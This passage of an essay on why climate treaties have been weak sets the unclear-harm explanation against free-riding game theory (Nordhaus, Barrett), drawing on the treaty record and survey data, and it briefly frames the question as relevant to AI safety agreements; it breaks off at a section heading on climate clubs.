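# Free riding or unclear harm: why climate treaties have been weak, and what that implies for AI safety

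## The record of climate treaties and two explanations for it

In climate treaties, states agree to limit their emissions of the greenhouse gases that warm the planet, chiefly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. The three main treaties are the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Almost every state has joined, but global emissions are well above their 1992 level.

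Researchers disagree about why climate treaties have been weak. Some argue that the harm is too diffuse, delayed and disputed to move governments to costly action. Others argue that governments understand the harm well enough, but each would pay the full cost of its own emissions cuts while sharing the benefit with every other country. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because an agreement to make AI systems safer, or to hold some of them back, would also require states to make sacrifices to reduce a danger they share.

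In this debate, "failure" means that climate treaties have failed by their own standard. They place weak obligations on their members, and emissions remain far above the levels that the agreed goals require. Nearly every state has joined, and the treaties may have reduced emissions, though nobody can observe what emissions would have been without them.

### From the framework convention to Paris

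The 1992 convention set an objective without specifying how much each party had to do. The parties agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they did not define "dangerous". Industrialised countries accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, in language so loose that no state could clearly breach it.

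The Kyoto Protocol added binding numerical limits on emissions for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it, exceeded its limit by a wide margin and left in 2012. Japan and Russia stayed in but took no targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment creating this period came into force on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

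Governments had meant to finish a successor to the Kyoto Protocol at Copenhagen in December 2009. Instead, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a three-page accord on the final night. It named 2°C as the limit for warming and invited each country to submit its own pledge. Several states objected, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Tuvalu, and the conference only "took note" of the text rather than adopting it.

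The Paris Agreement turned that improvised arrangement into a treaty. Its parties agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Under Article 4, every party, rich or poor, must submit a national plan (a nationally determined contribution, or NDC) and renew it every five years. Each party decides what goes into its plan. It must pursue measures towards its target but has no duty to reach it, and Article 15 requires the compliance committee to be "non-punitive".

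*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) describes the choice between the two designs as one between deep-but-narrow and broad-but-shallow agreements. Kyoto required a good deal of a few countries, while Paris lets each country decide what to offer, and nearly all of them joined. Harstad's models show how shallowness can itself attract members. The wide membership of Paris is therefore weak evidence that states have overcome whatever held them back at Kyoto, since they may have joined because joining required little of them.

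### The American withdrawals

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined the following February. *Strategic Climate Balancing* (Pring, 2026) recounts that President Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and that on 7 January 2026 the administration announced it would also quit the 1992 convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The second Paris exit took effect in January 2026. Leaving the convention is the larger step, because only the convention's members can join the Paris Agreement.

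The direct effect on emissions came mostly from changes in domestic law, not from leaving Paris. The agreement had never obliged the United States to meet its target, so withdrawal released it from little more than planning and reporting. Pring cites an estimate by Princeton's REPEAT Project that the repeal of clean-energy tax credits and other rollbacks would add about 190 million tonnes a year to American emissions by 2030 and 470 million by 2035. Pring also worries that when a major economy bears none of the cost of cutting emissions, others have less reason to keep paying. At least in public, other governments still support the agreement. Simon Stiell, who heads the UNFCCC secretariat, pointed out in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that 194 countries had reaffirmed Paris at the previous November's summit.

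The most recent summit, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political text. *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that delegates settled 36 agenda items, including climate finance and adaptation, but that disagreement over fossil fuels blocked the proposed pact. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, blames the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. The parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, which gives any determined group of states a near-veto.

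### Emissions and warming so far

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly comparison of what countries have promised with what their goals require. The environmental blog Desdemona Despair reprinted the summary of the latest edition as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The summary puts global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

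The pledges fall short of even the easier Paris goal, keeping warming below 2°C. If every country carried out its plan in full, emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15% below their 2025 level, but staying below 2°C requires a 24% cut. UNEP no longer considers it possible to stay within 1.5°C, or to exceed it by less than 0.1°C. The best path it still considers available for that goal requires a 45% cut by 2035, and warming on that path would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before coming back down by 2100.

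UNEP's projections of warming by the end of the century have moved as follows.

| Year of projection | If countries carry out their pledges | If current policies continue |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 to 3.5°C | – |
| 2024 | 2.6 to 2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Small year-to-year changes in projected warming are a poor measure of effort. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes in method and warned that the American exit from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (Global Issues, 2026) attributes the worse 2026 figure for pledges to that exit and to revised estimates of past emissions; new pledges made hardly any difference.

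The drop since 2015, between 0.4 and 0.9°C, is too large to dismiss in this way. UNEP credits the commitments that Paris inspired. But solar and wind power spread faster over the same decade than the most optimistic forecasts, and some of that growth would surely have happened without a treaty because the equipment became so cheap. It is unsettled how much of the drop is due to Paris, and the answer matters a good deal for choosing between the two explanations.

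### Public goods and free riding

Suppose ten households share a lake, and each has an old septic tank that leaks into it. A new tank costs $3,000. Each replacement makes the water cleaner, which is worth $500 to each of the ten households, whoever paid.

Cleaner water is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, including those who did not help pay for it. The $3,000 is the abatement cost, the cost of cutting a harmful emission or activity. A household that replaces its tank alone spends $3,000 and gets $500 worth of cleaner water. If all ten replace their tanks, each spends $3,000 and gets $5,000 worth, a net gain of $2,000. But a household that keeps its old tank while the other nine replace theirs gets $4,500 worth without paying anything. That household is free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Every household has the same incentive,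 so probably all ten will keep their leaking tanks.

Let *c* be the cost of one replacement, *b* the benefit it brings to each household and *n* the number of households. A household has reason to act alone only if *b* > *c*, but the group gains if *nb* > *c*. Free riding is therefore a problem when *b* < *c* < *nb*. A village might solve it with a by-law or a fine, but no world government can force a country to take part in a treaty or keep its promises under one, which is Harstad's starting point.

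Now suppose that the households do not know that the tanks are causing the problem. The water looks normal most of the year. Some of them blame a farm upstream, and they guess that a new tank would be worth only $200 to each household. That comes to $2,000 for all ten, less than the price of a tank, so by their own estimate even a perfectly enforced agreement would waste money. They lack legible harm, meaning damage that people can see, trace to its cause and agree about.

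A laboratory test that corrected the guess from $200 to $500 would give the households a reason to want an agreement, but it would not give any of them a reason to keep it. Even if the test put the benefit at $800, a household that held out while the others paid would be $2,200 better off than if it joined them.

### Five parts of legibility

People who call climate change an unclear threat may mean different things, and five are worth separating because a harm can be clear in one respect and unclear in another.

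- Visibility: whether people can perceive the damage, or the thing that causes it. Carbon dioxide has no colour or smell, and a degree of warming over a century is hard to notice beneath ordinary weather.
- Attribution to a cause: whether observers can trace the damage to an activity and to whoever carried it on. Scientists have settled that human emissions are warming the planet. Linking one flood to that warming takes a statistical argument about how much likelier the warming made it, and linking the flood to one country's emissions takes a longer argument still.
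- Nearness in time and place. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and part of it stays there for centuries, so most of the damage from a tonne that a power station in Ohio emits will fall outside the United States, much of it on people not yet born.
- Agreement on size. Economists who accept the same climate science put very different prices on a tonne of carbon dioxide, partly because they give different weight to future generations and to unlikely catastrophes.
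- A known danger point, meaning a level of the activity beyond which something much worse happens. The limits of 1.5 and 2°C look like danger points, but negotiators chose them. In the UNEP summary on Desdemona Despair, passing 1.5°C "does not mark a single uniform state of risk": each further fraction of a degree makes irreversible change in ice sheets, permafrost and ocean currents more likely.

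These parts have improved unevenly. Attribution is far stronger than it was in 1992, and heatwaves and floods have made some of the damage visible, but it is still unclear where any danger point lies. Someone who says the evidence has become clear while the treaties have stayed weak is right about the first two parts but may be wrong about the fifth.

The fifth also differs from the rest in its effect on incentives. If five tanks were already leaking and everyone around the lake knew that a sixth leak would kill the fish, the owner of the next failing tank could not expect others to make up for neglect, because that household's choice would decide whether the fish lived. Clearer evidence usually makes cooperation more valuable but leaves the temptation to free-ride. A sharp and well-known danger point can remove that temptation, provided that each party would lose more from the catastrophe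 than from doing its share to prevent it.

### What each explanation predicts

If unclear harm is the main obstacle, better evidence should strengthen treaties. Obligations should become stricter after major scientific assessments and after disasters that people connect with warming. Governments that accept the science should offer much more than governments that doubt it. States should also deal first with the environmental problems that cause the clearest damage, even where the remedy is expensive.

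If the incentive explanation is right, such evidence will produce concern, summits and ambitious goals, but little change in what states bind themselves to do. Cheaper cuts, or a penalty for staying out, should work better. If a new tank cost $400, each household around the lake would replace its own without any agreement, since it would get $500 worth of benefit from doing so. A charge of $2,600 on every household with a leaking tank would also be enough, because replacement costs a household $2,500 after its own share of the benefit. The nearest equivalent among states is a tariff on goods from countries that do not cut emissions. The incentive explanation therefore predicts that states will solve problems that are cheap to solve or where those who stay out are penalized, including some whose harm was never especially clear.

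Both explanations can be true. Voters and ministers may underrate the damage and also be unwilling to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to foreigners. Policy depends on which obstacle is binding, meaning that removing it alone would change the outcome. In the lake example, doubt is binding when the households believe that even full cooperation would not be worthwhile. Once they believe it would be, further proof achieves little, and the incentive to hold out becomes the binding obstacle. For climate, the binding obstacle may therefore have changed over time. It could have been doubt in the 1980s and incentives since then.

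The climate treaties alone cannot show whether free riding or unclear harm made them weak. Harstad counts only two global agreements to learn from, Kyoto and Paris, and calls them too few to deepen understanding much. They also differ in too many ways. Between 1997 and 2015, the science became firmer, clean energy became cheaper, China became the largest emitter, and negotiators changed the treaty's design. A fair test needs cases in which the harm became clearer while costs stayed high, or in which costs fell while the harm was still in dispute.

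## The case that the harm was too diffuse and disputed

Those who blame weak climate policy on the nature of the danger argue that people knew about it but were not moved to act. The best-known version of this view is what the sociologist Anthony Giddens, in *The Politics of Climate Change* (2011), calls Giddens's paradox. The dangers of warming are not "tangible, immediate or visible" in daily life, so many people do nothing concrete about them. But if they wait for disasters plainly caused by warming, they will act too late, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for so long.

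Giddens thinks the paradox affects governments as well as households. Voters know about warming but seldom think about it, and politicians respond with grand plans that contain very little. A government can promise other countries only the measures, such as fuel taxes or mine closures, that it can get through its legislature without losing the next election. If voters believe in warming but rank it below jobs and bills, ministers have a mandate to sign goals but not to accept costly obligations. The 1992 convention and the Paris Agreement fit this account fairly well, but free riding would produce the same sort of treaty, so they do not favour either explanation.

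Giddens offers better evidence in a passing example. Teenagers start smoking even though they have read on the packet that it kills, partly because they can hardly imagine being 40. Free riding can't explain this, because a teenager who refuses cigarettes bears any downside of refusing and gets nearly all the benefit. If a harm's distance can keep people from acting even when they can't free ride, it could surely weaken support for a climate treaty.

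### Learning from experience and learning from warnings

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber argues that people are moved to protect themselves more by worry than by calculation. They can come to worry by experiencing harm or by hearing it described. Weber considers experience more powerful, and in 2006 few people outside places such as the Arctic had noticed serious harm from warming.

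Weber illustrates the difference with two experiments using decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other deck, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so the average was also $9. In the first experiment, participants learned what the decks held by drawing as many cards as they liked, and only 24% then chose the safe deck. In the second, participants saw pie charts of the same payoffs, and 72% chose the safe deck. According to Weber, this is because people who learn by drawing cards give most weight to their latest draws, which usually don't include a rare bad card.

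People in these experiments did respond to statistics, since the pie charts made them more cautious, but uneventful experience made them more confident. A family whose house has never flooded is like a player who has drawn only $10 cards. When the bad card does come up, people who learn from experience overweight it for a while, so their concern is volatile. A government needs steadier support for a treaty that takes years to negotiate and decades to carry out.

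Another weakness of descriptions of climate change is that the harm they describe is delayed. In an experiment by Dutt and Gonzalez, people who read about a risk gambled more often when the bad outcome would come late than early. Timing made no difference to people who learned from experience, but nobody can learn about the climate of 2080 that way before deciding what to do about it.

Delay can also make people go back on their own plans. Weber describes research showing that people discount steeply between now and next year, but much less between five and six years from now. One common formula divides a future sum by 1 + *kt*, where *t* is the delay in years and *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 0.25 and a policy costs $100 and brings $115 a year later. Five years ahead, the policy looks worthwhile, because the cost counts as $44 and the benefit as $46. When the time comes, the cost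 counts in full and the benefit as only $92, so the same person would rather put it off. Voters who think like this will let a government pledge emissions cuts for 2035 and object when it starts to make them. Weber concedes that the formula mostly restates the behaviour, and suggests a likelier cause is that people picture distant events in abstract terms, which arouse little feeling, while the sacrifice is concrete and immediate.

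Concern about climate change also competes with other worries. Researchers in Argentina gave farmers a forecast of a bad season and found that the farmers then worried more about the weather and less about politics, although the political risk had not changed. Weber calls this a finite pool of worry, and suggests that the attacks of 11 September 2001 reduced Americans' concern about the environment in the same way. If that is right, a war or a recession can take away a negotiator's mandate even if nobody changes their mind about the science.

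### Floods, odds and the ozone hole

Even people who have suffered a disaster may not connect it with emissions. Warming changes the odds of heatwaves and heavy rain. LibreTexts' *Metaphors* compares carbon dioxide to steroids in baseball: a batter on steroids hits more home runs, but nobody can tell which ones the drug caused.

Suppose that warming has made a heatwave of a certain strength come once in ten years instead of once in fifty. Over a long period, four in every five such heatwaves would not have happened without the warming. In general, this fraction is 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, where *p*₀ is the yearly chance without warming and *p*₁ the chance with it. This is strong evidence about heatwaves as a class, but it does not show that emissions caused any particular one. A minister seeking authority for costly emissions cuts can say that warming made last summer's deaths more likely. An opponent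 can truthfully reply that there were heatwaves before there were power stations, which is a weaker argument but easier to follow.

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar compared warming with ozone depletion, a danger that the public grasped at once. In the 1980s scientists found that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Ungar's *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) attributes the public reaction partly to "bridging metaphors", familiar images that let people without scientific training understand a technical problem. The main one, according to Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse*, was that the ozone layer was a failing shield, like the one around the starship in *Star Trek*. Ungar also attributes the reaction to what he calls a hot crisis, a sense of immediate and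 concrete risk in everyday life. Susan Solomon, who helped to explain the ozone hole, similarly says in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss* that people understood that a thinner ozone layer meant more skin cancer.

Global warming had no image comparable to the ozone hole, and its one early crisis was brief. In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (1992), Ungar found that scientists' warnings drew little public attention until the American drought of 1988, and that this attention faded as the drought eased. The image of the ozone hole has lasted so long that people now mistakenly blame the hole for climate change. According to Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, eight in ten Spaniards think it is the main physical cause.

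Negotiators could therefore tell voters in one sentence what harm the ozone treaty would spare them, but explaining the benefits of a climate treaty required a long discussion of probability. Ungar's comparison is persuasive about public attention, but it cannot show that attention produced the ozone treaty, because ozone-destroying chemicals were also much cheaper to replace than fossil fuels.

### Organised doubt

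Some of the confusion about climate change was deliberate. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway (2011) trace the method to American cigarette makers, who wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product." A tobacco company only had to keep the safety of smoking in dispute, not prove it, because regulators and courts would hold back while the question was open. In their Los Angeles Times article *Seeds of doubt against climate science* (2010), they credit the strategy with helping to prevent most regulation of tobacco until 2009, nearly six decades after scientists had established that it causes cancer.

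Tobacco regulation was delayed within a single country, whose government could compel every company to obey, so free riding between states cannot explain the delay. A profitable industry, a slow-acting harm and repeated claims that the evidence was uncertain were enough to hold up regulation for half a century. Coal and oil companies had the same reason to delay limits, since each year without them meant another year of unrestricted sales.

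They also had help from some of the same people. The introduction to Oreskes and Conway's *Merchants of Doubt*, republished by Truthout, describes how the physicist Frederick Seitz ran a programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds from 1979 to 1985 that gave scientists $45 million for research useful in defending the company. In 1984 Seitz and two other physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that first defended President Reagan's missile shield and later turned to environmental science. In 1989 the three wrote a report questioning the evidence for global warming, and the White House invited them to brief the administration. "Everyone has read it. Everyone takes it seriously," an official said. Their motives were political as well as financial. Oreskes and Conway describe them as Cold Warriors who saw environmental regulation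 as creeping government control.

The fiercest attack came after the IPCC concluded in 1995 that humans had a "discernible" influence on the climate. Seitz wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in June 1996, eighteen months before the Kyoto conference, that the panel had deceived policymakers. His main target was Benjamin Santer, who had written the chapter on the causes of warming and revised it before publication. Santer had made the changes in response to other scientists' reviews, as the panel's rules required. The newspaper printed only parts of the replies from Santer and the panel's chairman.

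Oreskes and Conway show convincingly that the campaign existed and that its leaders had access to presidents. Its effect on the treaties is harder to establish. None of the conditions that the US Senate set for a climate treaty in 1997 concerned the science. Doubt about the science may still have influenced the vote, since senators who suspected that warming was natural would have found almost any cost too high. But senators could also have accepted the IPCC's report in full and voted the same way.

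### Real uncertainty and manufactured dispute

Some of the uncertainty the campaigners pointed to was real. For most of the treaties' history, scientists could say only that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 1.5 to 4.5°C. They knew less about the effects on particular regions, and even less about where any dangerous threshold might lie.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, emphasised scientific uncertainty in its case against the Kyoto Protocol. Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu* put the word "consensus" in quotation marks, and the institute's *Ozone Depletion's Lessons for Global Warming* called the relationship between carbon dioxide and temperature "poorly understood". That was partly fair, because scientists' estimates of warming ranged from 1.5°C to 4.5°C. But even the lowest estimate was above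 zero, and the institute itself accepted that humans had made some contribution.

The uncertainty also meant that the danger could be greater than scientists thought. Giddens considered it at least as likely that most scientists had underestimated the danger as that they had exaggerated it, and noted that the people who feared the worst were mostly practising scientists, unlike the sceptics. The organised critics argued only that the danger was exaggerated, and they changed their argument each time it was refuted. Oreskes and Conway describe how the same few critics first denied any warming, then called it natural, and finally said that people could adapt to it. If the sun were causing the warming, both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere above it should warm, whereas greenhouse gases should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. Santer and others found the pattern expected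 from greenhouse gases. By 2010, as Weber and Stern recount, the US National Research Council had high or very high confidence that the earth was warming and that most of the recent warming came from human activity.

The campaign made uncertainty about the size of the harm look like doubt that the harm exists. This matters for a negotiator's mandate, because doubt that the harm exists is a reason not to negotiate at all, while uncertainty about its size is a reason to argue over how deep the cuts should be.

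### Growing concern and weak treaties

Unclear harm does not easily explain why treaties stayed weak while public concern grew. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026), Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries during 2025. Three in four called climate change a serious threat to their country over the next 20 years, the highest share since the series began in 2019. The share who said they did not know fell from 18% to 11%.

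Defenders of the unclear-harm view reply that people can agree a danger exists without feeling it. The same survey gives them some support, because all the growth was among people who see a "somewhat serious" threat. The share who see a "very serious" one was 41% in 2019 and 40% in 2025, and in high-income countries it has fallen below half for the first time. Much of the overall rise came from China, where the pollsters had switched to online interviews by 2023, so the change in method may explain part of the trend. When people name the greatest risks to their daily safety, climate change comes after road accidents, crime, illness and the economy.

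Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) found a similar split in 31 countries. While 59% of respondents wanted their country to do more, climate change ranked 11th among current worries, and half would put low energy prices ahead of lower emissions. In all 26 countries that Ipsos had also surveyed in 2021, a smaller share now agreed that individuals who fail to act are failing future generations.

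Concern about climate change has not risen everywhere. Eco-Business' *The perceived seriousness of climate change is declining amid competing priorities* reports on a survey by the research firm GlobeScan, in which concern fell between 2024 and 2025 in all but two of 33 countries and territories, Japan and France. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in nine middle-income countries whether they expected climate change to harm them personally. Concern was lower than in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement, in five of the countries, including India and Brazil, and higher in three. In Germany, the University of Hamburg's *Results from Down2Earth survey* finds that 26% of people doubt that climate change exists. That share had held steady until 2021 and has since risen.

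But the reply becomes unfalsifiable if every weak treaty counts as proof that people did not really feel the danger. Willingness to pay is a fairer test. In the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022, about 69% of nearly 130,000 respondents in 125 countries said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, a sum within the range of estimates of what cutting emissions would cost. The question was hypothetical, but in an American sample, people who said yes also gave 43% more to a climate charity when they had real money to give. These figures make it unlikely that the public feels no danger, although support may be lower when the question mentions energy bills, as the Ipsos result suggests.

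People also underestimate how willing others are to pay. Respondents to the World Poll guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would pay, and those who guessed higher were more willing to pay themselves. *Alone together* found the same error in rich countries, but not in China or India.

| | See climate change as a very serious threat | Think most people in their country do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 10% |
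| European Union | 52% | 24% |
| India | 33% | 31% |
| China | 23% | 29% |

Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that American and European governments may struggle to act with conviction because of this gap. If so, the uncertainty has been partly about how strong public support is, and another report on the physical danger would do little to reduce it.

Evidence on whether experiencing climate damage raises concern is mixed. If living with the damage creates alarm, people in the most vulnerable countries should feel the most threatened, but the foundation found almost no correlation (0.06) between a country's vulnerability and its people's sense of threat. Weber partly allows for this, since a disaster raises concern about warming only if people connect the two. But the share of people willing to give 1% of their income was higher in the hottest fifth of countries (77%) than in the coldest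 (64%), and higher in poor countries than in rich ones.

Governments do not always wait for public concern either. Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* describes EU countries pressing ahead with ambitious climate laws while concern declined. In the Ipsos results, 55% of respondents would pay more for energy if it made their country independent of foreign suppliers, which fits the unclear-harm and free-riding explanations equally well. Dependence on foreign gas is easier to feel than warming over a century, but a country also keeps the benefit of energy independence, while most of the benefit of cutting its emissions goes abroad.

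Giddens attributed weak public concern to more than the invisibility of the danger. *A reflection on "Giddens's paradox"*, by Johnston and Deeming, lists free riding, funded disinformation and the difficulty of understanding risk among his reasons. In a later article, Giddens expected more from bilateral and regional accords than from emissions targets agreed at the United Nations. Smaller accords would not make the danger more visible, but they would give each member fewer countries to free-ride on.

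## The case that free riding and the cost of cuts decide the outcome

A government that fully accepted the climate science would still have reason to cut its emissions only a little, because most of the damage from those emissions falls on other countries. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus calculated how much countries would cut if each acted in its own interest. In his model, those cuts fall far enough short of what would be best for all countries together to explain weak climate treaties, even if nobody doubts the danger.

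### What a country does on its own

The social cost of carbon is the worldwide damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A country's domestic cost of carbon is its share of that damage. Nordhaus assumes that this share is proportional to the country's economic output, so a country with a tenth of world output bears a tenth of the social cost.

Each country in the model tries to maximise its output, less what it spends on cutting emissions and less the damage it suffers from everyone's emissions. The first cuts are cheap and later ones cost more. A country acting alone therefore keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost more than the damage it would prevent at home. A tax on emissions equal to the domestic cost of carbon would bring about exactly those cuts. If θ is the country's share of world output and γ is the social cost of carbon, this tax, or carbon price,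 is

τ = θγ

If countries counted the damage to everyone, they would all price carbon at γ, the efficient level. To find the average price when each acts alone, Nordhaus weights each country's price by its share of world output, θ, which gives γ × Σθ². The sum of squared shares, Σθ², is the Herfindahl index, which measures how much a few large members dominate a group. It is about 12% for the world's economies, so countries acting alone would, on average, price carbon at about 12% of the efficient level. Nordhaus's more detailed 2010 model, with 12 regions, gave 11%.

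Suppose the world has ten equal countries and the social cost of carbon is $100 a tonne. Each country bears $10 of the damage from any tonne, so each sets a carbon price of $10. If two agree to count the damage to both, they set a price of $20, and if all ten agree, they set a price of $100. Nordhaus shows that pairs of identical countries are stable and that groups of more than three are not. The ten countries would therefore settle into five pairs with a price of $20, a fifth of the efficient price.

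Actual carbon prices have been about as low as the model predicts. Nordhaus had put the social cost of carbon at about $25 a tonne, and the model predicts a price of 12% of that, or $3. Nordhaus and Brunnermeier's *Climate Compacts to Combat Free Riding in International Climate Agreements* (2021) reports that the average price over all emissions in 2019 was $1.70 a tonne, and that about 80% of the world's emissions carried no price. The comparison is rough, because governments also cut emissions through regulations and subsidies that don't appear in a carbon price.

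### Why coalitions stay small

All ten countries in the example would be better off charging $100 than $20, but a treaty that set a $100 price would not last. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies which treaties can survive when no outside authority can enforce them. A self-enforcing treaty is one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett assumes that members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

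*The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources* (1995), a report from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives an example of Barrett's method with ten identical countries. The example's numbers match the $100 case if its units are millions of tonnes and millions of dollars.

| Countries in the treaty | Price that members charge | Net gain of each member ($m) | Net gain of each outsider ($m) | World total ($m) |
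|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | $20 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | $30 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | $40 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | $90 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | $100 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When all ten countries are in the treaty, each gains $20,000 million. If one country leaves, it gains $32,600 million, because it drops its own expensive cuts while the other nine still charge $90. A country continues to gain more by leaving as the treaty shrinks to four members, when staying brings $5,600 million and leaving brings $6,200 million. With three members, a country gains $4,600 million either way. With two, leaving would cost it $200 million, so it stays.

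The limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose each country gains *w* from every tonne cut, whoever cuts it, and that cutting *q* tonnes costs a country *cq*²/2. A country acting alone cuts *w/c* tonnes. In a coalition of *m* members, each member counts the benefit to all *m* and so cuts *mw/c* tonnes.

Now suppose one member leaves. It reduces its own cuts by (*m* − 1)*w/c*. The other *m* − 1 members stop counting the benefit to the leaver, so each of them cuts *w/c* less. Total cuts fall by 2(*m* − 1)*w/c*, and the leaver loses *w* for every tonne of that, or 2(*m* − 1)*w*²/*c*. In return it saves (*m*² − 1)*w*²/2*c* on its own cuts. It has reason to stay only if the saving is no greater than the loss:

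(*m*² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(*m* − 1), or *m*² − 4*m* + 3 ≤ 0

The left side of the second inequality equals (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3), which is zero or less only when *m* is between 1 and 3. A third member is indifferent between joining and staying out. FAO assumes it joins, and Nordhaus assumes it doesn't, so his example has pairs.

The size of the harm cancels out, because *w*²/*c* multiplies both sides. If the social cost of carbon doubled to $200, each country would charge $20 alone and $40 in a pair, and would cut twice as much, but a treaty could still hold no more than three members. The world's loss from failing to cooperate would quadruple, from $162 billion to $648 billion in the example. So if a scientific report persuaded every government that the damage was twice what it had thought, they would make larger cuts, but none would have a new reason to stay in a large treaty.

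The cost of cuts cancels out in the same way. If *c* halves, every country cuts twice as much, but the limit is still three. Cheaper clean energy therefore helps mainly by leading countries to cut more for their own benefit. If it became cheap enough, they would need no treaty, just as the households around the lake would need no agreement to buy a $400 tank.

The exact limit depends on assuming that each further tonne of cuts is worth as much as the last. FAO reports that Barrett tried other formulas and found stable treaties with anywhere from no members to every country. But when there were many countries, most of them joined only if full cooperation was hardly better than acting alone.

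### Why large gains do not hold a treaty together

Governments deal with each other year after year, so they might enforce a treaty by threatening to stop cutting emissions if anyone leaves. According to a well-known result in game theory, such threats can sustain cooperation among any number of players who are patient enough. Barrett argues in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997) that countries would hurt themselves by carrying out the threat, so diplomats who can meet and renegotiate would agree not to do it.

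In the lake example, suppose the ten households have agreed to replace their tanks, for a gain of $2,000 each, and one backs out. The other nine could threaten to keep their old tanks too, but the tenth household ignores the threat because it knows they would still gain $1,500 each by replacing them.

Now suppose a tank costs $4,600 instead of $3,000. If one household backs out, the other nine would lose $100 each by going ahead, so they really would give up. The tenth household would then lose its gain too, so it keeps its promise. An agreement among all ten can therefore hold, but each household gains only $400 from it.

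In Barrett's model, full cooperation is self-enforcing only if, after one member left, the others would no longer gain by continuing to cooperate. Each member's net gain then cannot exceed the benefit it gets from one other member's contribution. With 200 countries, that is at most about 0.5 per cent of what each country spends. Barrett therefore concludes that a treaty can keep nearly all states together only when the total gain is small. In both the one-off and repeated models in his 1994 paper, treaties also add little when many countries share a resource.

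The same reasoning applies to the debate over whether treaties need penalties. Chayes and Chayes had pointed out that states mostly keep their treaty promises, even though treaties seldom provide for sanctions and states seldom use them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states comply easily because they avoid signing demanding treaties. Barrett takes neither side on compliance, but he shows that deep cooperation could fail even if every state kept its word, because no norm of international law obliges a state to sign. A treaty that can deter its members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, because a member that cheats can at worst behave like a non-member.

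A climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts. Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) describes how negotiators achieve one of these at the expense of another. The 1992 convention had wide membership and perfect compliance because it required no cuts. After the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before they would ratify. The credit kept them in the treaty but reduced what it achieved. Russia and other former communist countries joined with limits far above their actual emissions, so they had spare permits to sell.

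Barrett also looks at promises states made outside a treaty. A conference in Toronto in 1988 called for global carbon dioxide emissions to fall 20% by 2005, but by 2004 they had risen 32%. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg had each pledged to meet the Toronto target on their own, and none did. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did too. They refused, and the Community dropped the plan. Free riding would produce these failures, but governments whose voters did not care much about warming might have done the same.

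### The climate club

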